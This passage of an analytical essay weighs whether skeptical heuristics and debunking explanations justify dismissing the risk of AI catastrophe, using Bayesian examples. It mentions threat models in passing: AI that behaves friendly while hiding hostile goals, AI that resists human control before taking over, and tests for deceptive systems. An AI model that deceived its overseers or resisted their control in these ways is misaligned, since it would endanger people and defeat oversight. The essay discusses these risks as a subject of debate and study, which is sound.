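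Three of the heuristics no longer apply. Some of the people warning of catastrophe are insiders. The September warning of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, as Wennerberg notes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year, misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting damage. AI systems are also no longer dumb as doorknobs, since some can do work that would take a skilled programmer a day. And forecasters who expect AI to match the researchers at leading labs in 2027 don't think the danger is far off. Someone who relied on these three heuristics should be less confident now.

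Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend the fifth heuristic in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with goals very different from ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and his co-authors point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a system's goals, because developers trained the system to behave that way. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office has poisoned them, which is possible but not something you would believe without specific evidence.

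A commenter answered that the dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems were very capable, so people have to rely on logical arguments until then. This is a fair reply, but if present systems would be friendly whether or not later ones will be dangerous, their friendliness is evidence neither of safety nor for the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares. The comparison with cookies also has a weakness. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people who bring food to work, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence.

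### Failed predictions of apocalypse

The second heuristic has the most historical examples. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, with nuclear war in mind, put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) adds that H. G. Wells declared soon after the Second World War that the end of all life was close and unavoidable, and that Hans Morgenthau, a prominent political scientist, thought in 1979 that the world was heading inevitably for nuclear war. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares forecasts of AI doom to Paul Ehrlich's prediction in *The Population Bomb* that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and to *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to support similar fears.

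Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes a pattern that has recurred since the First World War. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then tell a vivid story, on much weaker evidence, in which it happens within a decade or two. Activists and novelists leave out the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years most people lose interest. On this account, the mistake is to conclude that a catastrophe will happen soon because it could happen.

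Landau-Taylor thinks forecasts of superintelligence make the same mistake. One example is a 2020 report on when AI would transform the world. To simplify the analysis, it assumed a path of development that it called "relatively unrealistic", which is a real weakness. But forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so the charge of saying "soon" without good reason fits forecasts of AI's abilities less well than forecasts of famine or nuclear war.

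We can estimate how much a run of failures should lower someone's credence. Suppose she starts with no idea how often such predictions come true and thinks every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After n failures and no successes, a formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next prediction will come true:

1 / (n + 2)

Ten failures give a chance of 1/12, or about 8%. It takes 48 failures to bring that down to 2%, and 98 to reach 1%. She could reasonably end up lower if she already thought such predictions rarely come true, but a list of ten or twenty failures can't by itself justify a credence of one in a million.

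The lists of failed predictions also have gaps. Ehrlich predicted a famine and Morgenthau a war, and neither is the same as extinction. A list of failed warnings also leaves out the ones that came true, such as the prediction between the world wars that aircraft would bomb cities indiscriminately. Other predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor credits industry with cleaning up the pollution that was supposed to make the world uninhabitable, but adds that most wealthy countries required companies to do it.

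Don Howard's *Apocalyptomania* cites the poor record of technology forecasting as a reason not to fear AI. Howard's example is a 1937 report for President Roosevelt that failed to anticipate nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, although scientists already had the basis for most of them. But the report predicted too little change, so its failure is hardly a reason to dismiss people who predict a lot. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology has become more destructive since 1918 and that we should judge each prediction on its merits.

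### Whether survival is evidence of safety

One reply to these failed predictions is that nobody could be around to see a prediction of extinction come true. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that observers will always find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous the world is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from existing.

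This reply doesn't affect most of the predictions on the lists. If Ehrlich had been right about the 1970s, plenty of people would have lived to remember the famine. It applies better to Russell's, since nobody would be discussing his odds if humanity had died out.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is evidence of low risk even in such cases. Defenders of the reply compare us to a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, but she learns nothing from this about how many small ones there are. Thomas answers that she learns nothing because the size of the holes usually doesn't depend on what is in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Similarly, people are much more likely to still be here if the risk has been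 low.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. If she learned that Earth had gone for many generations without a volcanic eruption that ended all life, she would conclude that such eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same information and should draw the same conclusion.

Suppose you think the risk to humanity in 1963 was equally likely to have been 75%, as Russell thought, or 5%. Humanity had a 25% chance of surviving if Russell was right and a 95% chance if the risk was 5%. Its survival should therefore lower your credence in Russell's figure from 50% to about 21%, but it doesn't refute him.

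Some disagreement remains about how to reason from one's own existence. Commenters on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper, applied the two leading rules to examples. In one with two inhabited planets, observers who survived the first period lowered their credence in the more dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 36% under one rule and 39% under the other. Only an unusual rule, which nobody seems to have defended, would have kept them from lowering it.

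Survival is therefore evidence, but mostly about older dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years to calculate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Only survivors can do this calculation, but correcting for that changed such limits by less than a factor of two in their simplest model. If extinction had been very likely, the few species that lasted long enough to produce scientists would probably have done so quickly, and those scientists would have found that their species had a short history.

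Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that they cannot give the same guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. The same must be true of superintelligence. History gives us reason to be almost certain that no asteroid will wipe out humanity this century, but no reason to be equally sure about AI.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Sceptics compare the AI risk claim with earlier predictions of doom. People who fear AI could instead compare superintelligence with the arrival of a more capable species. More than 99% of species that have ever existed are extinct, including every human species except ours, and some people suspect that our ancestors helped wipe out the others.

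The comparison with other species has its own problems. Species often last hundreds of thousands of years, so the fact that most die out is no reason to expect human extinction this century unless AI would compete with humans as another species might, which the sceptic denies. Both sides have to decide what AI is like before they can choose a comparison, and that is much of what they disagree about.

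The disagreement makes a very low credence hard to defend. Suppose someone thinks two comparisons are equally likely to be right, one giving a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other a 10% chance. Her credence should be about 5%, because the average depends almost entirely on the higher figure. For her credence to be as low as 0.2%, she would have to be about 99% sure that the comparison giving 0.1% was right.

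### Refusing to follow an argument one cannot answer

It can be sensible not to believe the argument for catastrophe even if you find nothing wrong with it, according to Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth like this for several rounds.

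Reading other cranks changed Alexander's mind. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and decided to believe the professors. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion.

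A law student who commented on the essay gives an example where this policy might have prevented great harm. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law at a time when many educated people found the arguments for eugenics very convincing. Only Pierce Butler dissented. He gave no reasons, so he may have had a good argument, or he may have refused to follow a bad one.

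Most people are not completely helpless, so a convincing argument should affect them to some extent. Suppose a listener has a credence of 2% that AI will cause a catastrophe. Sound arguments convince her 80% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. To keep things simple, suppose also that the argument she hears is sound if the catastrophe is coming and unsound if it isn't. If the argument convinces her, Bayes' rule gives:

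posterior odds = (2 / 98) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4 / 49

Odds of 4 to 49 are a credence of 4/53, or about 7.5%. We can also imagine 1,000 claims that seem as unlikely to her as this one. Twenty are true, and she finds the arguments for 16 of them convincing. The other 980 are false, but she finds the arguments for 196 of them convincing. So of the 212 claims whose arguments she finds convincing, only 16 are true.

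She can therefore find the argument convincing, have no answer to it and still reasonably think it more than 90% likely to be wrong. How far her credence should rise depends on how often unsound arguments fool her:

| How often unsound arguments convince her | Her credence after a convincing argument |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2% |
| 40% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 25% |

Even 7.5% may be too high if she has heard only the most persuasive of many arguments. Suppose people who fear AI try out ten different arguments and repeat whichever one works. If all ten are unsound and each has an independent 20% chance of convincing her, the chance that at least one will is 89%. Being convinced then gives her hardly any evidence, so her credence should rise only to about 2.2%.

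### What a credence of 7.5% allows

Someone with a credence of 7.5% can say that she doesn't believe AI will cause a catastrophe. She can't so easily reject the AI risk claim, which requires only a substantial chance of one. Anyone who thought her house had a 7.5% chance of burning down this year would take precautions. The calculation therefore supports disbelief in a catastrophe much better than it supports ignoring the danger.

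The figure is lower if the argument's conclusion is more modest. Many people who fear AI conclude only that there is, say, a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the listener is 7.5% confident that they are right and thinks there is no risk otherwise, her credence in a catastrophe should be 20% of 7.5%, or 1.5%. Some people would still call this risk substantial.

Alexander's solution also gives sceptics less support than they might hope. He stopped judging arguments about ancient history for himself and trusted the experts. Someone who did the same with AI would find that the experts disagree. If she adopted the median estimate of 5% from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, she would more than double her 2%.

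Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also sees that what sounds too weird to believe depends on upbringing, since in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He is glad that some people follow strange arguments anyway, because only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

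### Whether heuristics still count once someone has examined the arguments

People who fear AI often accept that the heuristics are a reasonable guide to what deserves attention, but say people should stop relying on them once they have examined the evidence properly. *Memetic Judo #1* calls the comparison with doomsday prophets valid but weak, and asks anyone who uses it to examine the arguments themselves too. Similarly, statistics about smuggling can help a customs officer decide whether to open a suitcase, but they no longer matter once she has searched it thoroughly.

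This is right for anyone who can decide whether the arguments are sound. But the argument for catastrophe depends on forecasts about systems that don't exist yet, so even a careful reader will be unsure of several premises. Where that reader is unsure, the failure of past predictions is still relevant. It matters more to a reader who judges such arguments badly, as Alexander's experience with Velikovsky suggests.

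A reader who can't settle the matter herself can still find out how well the argument withstands criticism. *The failure of counter-arguments argument* attributes only 30% of the strength of the case for AI risk to the argument itself, and 70% to the failure of the replies. Suppose that an able critic has a 70% chance of producing a convincing rebuttal if the argument is unsound, and a 20% chance if it is sound. If the critic fails, her credence should rise from 7.5% to about 18%. If the critic succeeds, it should fall to about 2.3%, almost back to where she started.

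These figures depend on her ability to tell whether a rebuttal has failed, and she can't leave that judgment to the people who made the argument. She should also count it against the argument if able critics remain unconvinced after hearing the answers to their objections.

Heuristics can mislead experts too. A seismologist who announces every morning that there will be no major earthquake that day will almost always be right, but her forecasts are no use to people who need a warning. If AI experts dismiss the danger only because predictions of doom usually fail, they have no more information than the listener who started at 2% for the same reason, so their agreement should not lower her credence. An expert who has studied the argument and can say which premise is false gives her a much better reason to lower it. Barnett and colleagues try to provide such a reason by arguing that AI will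 pass through stages in which it can resist some human control but can't yet take over, which would leave people time to find and correct its faults.

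## Debunking explanations aimed at people who fear AI

Barnett and his co-authors dispute the premises of the argument for catastrophe, but other sceptics prefer to explain why people believe it. Jacob Coxon gave them an occasion in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. Within about ten weeks, essayists had traced the fear of AI to a death wish, the history of one small community, the AI industry's storytelling, and apocalyptic religion.

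People who fear AI resent such explanations. Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three (Pinker 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). He complained that the psychologist Steven Pinker had said, or helped others to say, "that we're only scared of AI because we're male" and that nobody should trust people with "unconventional lifestyles". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied attacking anyone and said that he criticises ideas, not people, though some of his best-known remarks about AI are about where the ideas come from.

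### What sceptics blame for the fear

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and a system could be very intelligent without wanting to rule anyone. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* adds that people might not connect intelligence with dominance if they had evolved from elephants or orangutans.

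The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks people project the behaviour of businesses onto AI. His 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* discusses an imaginary AI so determined to pick strawberries that it destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang points out that technology companies already pursue growth this way, and concludes that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism".

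Other writers attribute fear of AI to a more general fear of strange minds. A 2017 Quillette article compares it to people's fear of capable outsiders, which also extends to aliens and ghosts. *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) argues that people can't accept that mere matter can think, so they imagine an immaterial mind inside the machine. On this account, the combination of mind and machine frightens them, and they mistake their fright for a sign that the machine is hostile.

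Pinker also told Big Think that the fear comes from the myths of Prometheus and Pandora, and some scholars offer religious explanations. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) finds that books by AI enthusiasts follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, with machines expected to free people from their bodies and give them eternal life. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, likens Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 to a preacher's vision of paradise. Both explain hope for AI more directly than fear of it, because believers in a coming paradise usually expect to reach it, while people who fear AI often expect that everyone will die and nobody will be saved.

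Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) suggests that fear of death draws people to grand stories about technology. Rensin's *We Want AI to Kill Us All* (2026) uses Freud to argue almost the opposite, that people talk about AI killing everyone because they long for it. The two explanations could fit different people, but a debunker who can use either one could explain away anyone's views.

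On an online forum where many people fear AI, one contributor asked readers to suppose that many very clever people had suffered trauma before they could talk, and that this affected how they saw the danger. The contributor concluded only that such influences would make it harder to know whether AI is safe. A critic replied that, for this explanation to hold, the trauma would have to distort accomplished researchers' judgement about AI but not about subjects where others can check their work. Another suggested explanation was that believing the world is doomed gives people an excuse to avoid everyday chores.

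Status may also explain some fear of AI. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that people at technology companies have spread a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. On this view, they think AI is dangerous because they think they are geniuses. Someone whose standing depends on being clever might also be especially alarmed by the prospect of a cleverer machine.

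### Does projection explain the fear?

Ichikawa's three conditions also apply to explanations of fear. The projection explanation easily meets the last, since someone who saw her own ambitions in every intelligent thing would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous. But there is little evidence that people project their ambitions this way, and the remark about elephants is openly speculative. A psychologist could test whether people who enjoy power over others are more afraid of AI, and whether they stay afraid of a clever system that has nothing to gain from power.

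Projection also fails to predict what many worried people believe. The usual argument for AI risk rests on the premise that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and it doesn't require AI to want to dominate anyone. A chess program captures its opponent's queen because this helps it win, and we can predict the capture without attributing alpha-male psychology to the program. Pinker's explanation may be right about people who picture a robot tyrant, but it doesn't apply to people who fear AI because of this argument.

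Pinker answered them in 2015 with an argument about AI instead of psychology. He wrote that an AI would endanger people while pursuing some other goal only if it arrived faster than people could design precautions, and that progress was "hype-defyingly slow". Anyone can check the claim about progress, and AI has since improved much faster than most forecasters expected. People might still have enough time to design precautions, but slow progress is no longer a reason to think so.

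Even if Chiang is right that people learned to fear AI by watching companies pursue profit at everyone else's expense, they learned from a real example of something powerful with a badly chosen goal. That example may be a poor guide to AI, but it isn't obviously irrelevant the way a childhood trauma would be.

### Do commercial interests explain it?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this explanation. Companies might call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful, talk about extinction to distract people from present harms, or hope that governments will let only a few big companies build AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* sums up the first version as "The paranoia is the marketing."

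If money explained the fear, people with no stake in AI companies should be much less worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher. Comparing them directly with company employees would be a better test, but a financial stake in AI companies is a poor explanation of why so many academics are worried.

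Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of AI with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. If a financial interest in AI explained the fear, the interest should have come first. His interests may affect what he says now, but they weren't the source of the idea.

Some people have also risked or lost money by giving warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Yoshua Bengio risked his reputation by saying he regretted his life's work. Yann LeCun, by contrast, isn't worried about AI and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

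Even people who stay at the companies give warnings that are poor advertising. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

These sacrifices are good evidence that people mean what they say, but not that they are right. Suppose a researcher would come to believe in the danger with probability 0.3 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't. Her belief is then evidence for the danger with a likelihood ratio of 3. If she gives up a fortune to warn people, you can be surer that she believes it, but the ratio is still 3. People have made great sacrifices for false beliefs too. A warning can also bring rewards other than money, such as Coxon's enormous audience.

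Commercial interest therefore explains very little of the belief among researchers. It is still a reason to check a company's claims about its own products, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

### Does selection explain it?

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study how to prevent it. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes how members of the rationalist community around Yudkowsky went on to seek the public's trust on AI. Samuel (2025), in the Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, notes that Yudkowsky persuaded some of his followers so thoroughly that they joined the major AI companies to make them safer.

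Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument for catastrophe and it convinces 100 of them. Half of those 100 become AI safety researchers, but only 10 of the other 900 do. Then 50 of the field's 60 researchers, or 83%, believe the argument. An outsider might be impressed that so many experts agree, although the argument convinced only a tenth of the people who heard it. The experts would agree even if the argument were bad, as with philosophers and Nozick's experience machine.

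This explanation meets all three conditions better than the other two if it is meant to explain why safety researchers agree. People choose their careers partly by what they believe, so we would expect safety researchers to be worried whether or not AI is dangerous. But this doesn't explain why the first 100 people found the argument convincing. It also doesn't undermine any particular researcher's reasons, since a good argument might have convinced her before she entered the field.

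Selection could have a different effect on AI researchers in general. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to build it, so these researchers could be less worried than if people entered the field at random. That would make the 2024 survey's results harder to explain away.

The fears of people inside AI companies are harder to interpret. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) describes a claim by Samuel Marks of Anthropic that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. They may have seen something worrying, or worried people may have sought out those jobs. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking new employees to estimate the risk from AI on their first day and again a year later, including those who had left by then. If people with access to the newest systems became more worried than similar people without it, selection wouldn't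 explain the difference.

### The same bias on both sides

People who fear AI and sceptics sometimes blame the same feature of human psychology for each other's mistakes. PauseAI thinks people dismiss the danger because of normalcy bias, which leads them to expect life to continue as usual. It notes that survivors of the September 11 attacks waited an average of six minutes before leaving the towers. Sceptics have blamed the fear of AI on status quo bias.

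| Psychological cause | How it could produce fear | How it could produce complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the status quo | Change looks dangerous | People expect life to go on as usual |
| Availability | Films and myths make a robot uprising easy to picture | Nobody remembers an extinction |
| Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of conflicting beliefs | People can't accept that matter thinks, so they imagine a hostile spirit in the machine | Warnings conflict with what people believe, so they reject them |
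| Fear of death | It draws people to grand stories about technology | People avoid thinking about their own death |
| Vanity | AI's inventors think only geniuses could make something so dangerous | People can't accept that a machine could surpass them |

If a bias could as easily make someone calm about AI as afraid of it, it doesn't explain either reaction. Suppose the availability heuristic, judging by what comes to mind, makes half of the people who use it afraid of AI and leaves the other half calm, and that people who don't use it are also evenly divided. Then a person's fear is no evidence that she uses the heuristic (the likelihood ratio is 1), and knowing that she uses it wouldn't help you predict her opinion. A debunker who blames availability after learning her opinion would have blamed it just as readily if she had held the opposite one.

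The bias might still affect both groups. Perhaps one person remembers *The Terminator* while another remembers the millennium bug, which experts warned about and did little damage. The explanation then depends on which example comes to mind, so a debunker has to find that out. An experimenter could remind people of one or the other at random and see whether their estimates of the danger moved in the predicted directions.

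Appeals to status quo bias conflict less than they seem to, because wanting things to stay the same is different from expecting them to. Someone who wants things to stay the same may oppose AI, someone who expects them to may doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the same person could easily do both. Neither attitude predicts the belief that AI will kill everyone, so status quo bias seems to explain disbelief better than it explains fear.

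### The symmetry problem

If a sceptic should distrust her calm because she would feel it whether or not AI was dangerous, then a believer in AI risk should distrust her fear if she would feel it either way. Because of this symmetry problem, anyone who uses debunking explanations against one side has to say why they don't work equally well against the other.

Answering one debunking explanation with another doesn't help, because the two sides could do this forever without learning anything about AI. PauseAI argues that people call the AI safety movement a cult or a marketing campaign because this is more comforting than believing the warnings. A sceptic could reply that campaigners like this theory because it saves them from answering their critics.

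One response is that the explanations cancel out and leave everyone's opinion where it was. This is usually wrong. Suppose the premises alone would give you a credence of 10% in catastrophe. You also have a sense of dread, which you think has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of catastrophe, and an independent sense that the idea is absurd, which has a ratio of 1/2. If you take both feelings at face value:

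posterior odds = (1 / 9) × 4 × (1 / 2) = 2 / 9

Your credence is then 2/11, or about 18%. If someone completely debunks both feelings, it should return to 10%. Debunking both would leave your credence unchanged only if the two feelings were equally strong evidence and the two explanations were equally successful. There is no reason to assume that a measured bias and a theory about childhood trauma succeed equally well as explanations.

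Another response is to compare the evidence and keep the explanations that have more of it. This is reasonable, since one side may be more biased. But people judge explanations of their own beliefs more harshly, so they should be suspicious if the comparison favours them. The better-supported explanations on each side are also compatible. Exponential growth bias is a reason to think AI will become more capable than most of the public expects, and selection is a reason to put less weight on AI safety researchers' agreement that it will be dangerous. Neither explanation shows whether people could control such AI.

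The best of the three responses is that both kinds of explanation reduce the weight of who believes what, so people should go back to the premises. It doesn't require the explanations to be equally good, and it directs attention to questions that evidence about AI can help to answer. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly over forecasts and over causes and effects, and better explanations of how anyone's childhood shaped their views won't settle those disagreements. The title of Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also suggests focusing on the premises.

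Going back to the premises is harder than it sounds, however. Samuel, who has training in philosophy, usually finds it easy to compare an argument with the reply to it. But when she compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book with the view that AI is a normal technology, she found each convincing in turn and could hardly consider both at once. She likens this to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. She concludes that she was comparing two worldviews, each combining assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting that evidence, methods of prediction and values.

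Samuel's diagnosis applies to both sides, despite her essay's title, and it doesn't debunk either. The parts of a worldview may fit together because they are true. Samuel advises taking each story apart to look for a faulty assumption or a hidden value. This should help, because someone who can't judge a whole story about the future may still be able to judge whether a particular safety test would catch a deceptive system. But their opinion of the whole story can affect how they judge the test, so they might do well to decide beforehand what result would change their mind.

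The response is also too demanding for people who can't assess the premises. They have to rely on someone else's judgment, and explanations of why people hold their beliefs can help them decide whose. A researcher who entered the field doubting the risk and became worried is a more reliable guide than one who joined because she was already afraid. An expert who has studied the arguments, owns no shares in AI companies and remains unconvinced is likewise more reliable than an executive who has never read them.
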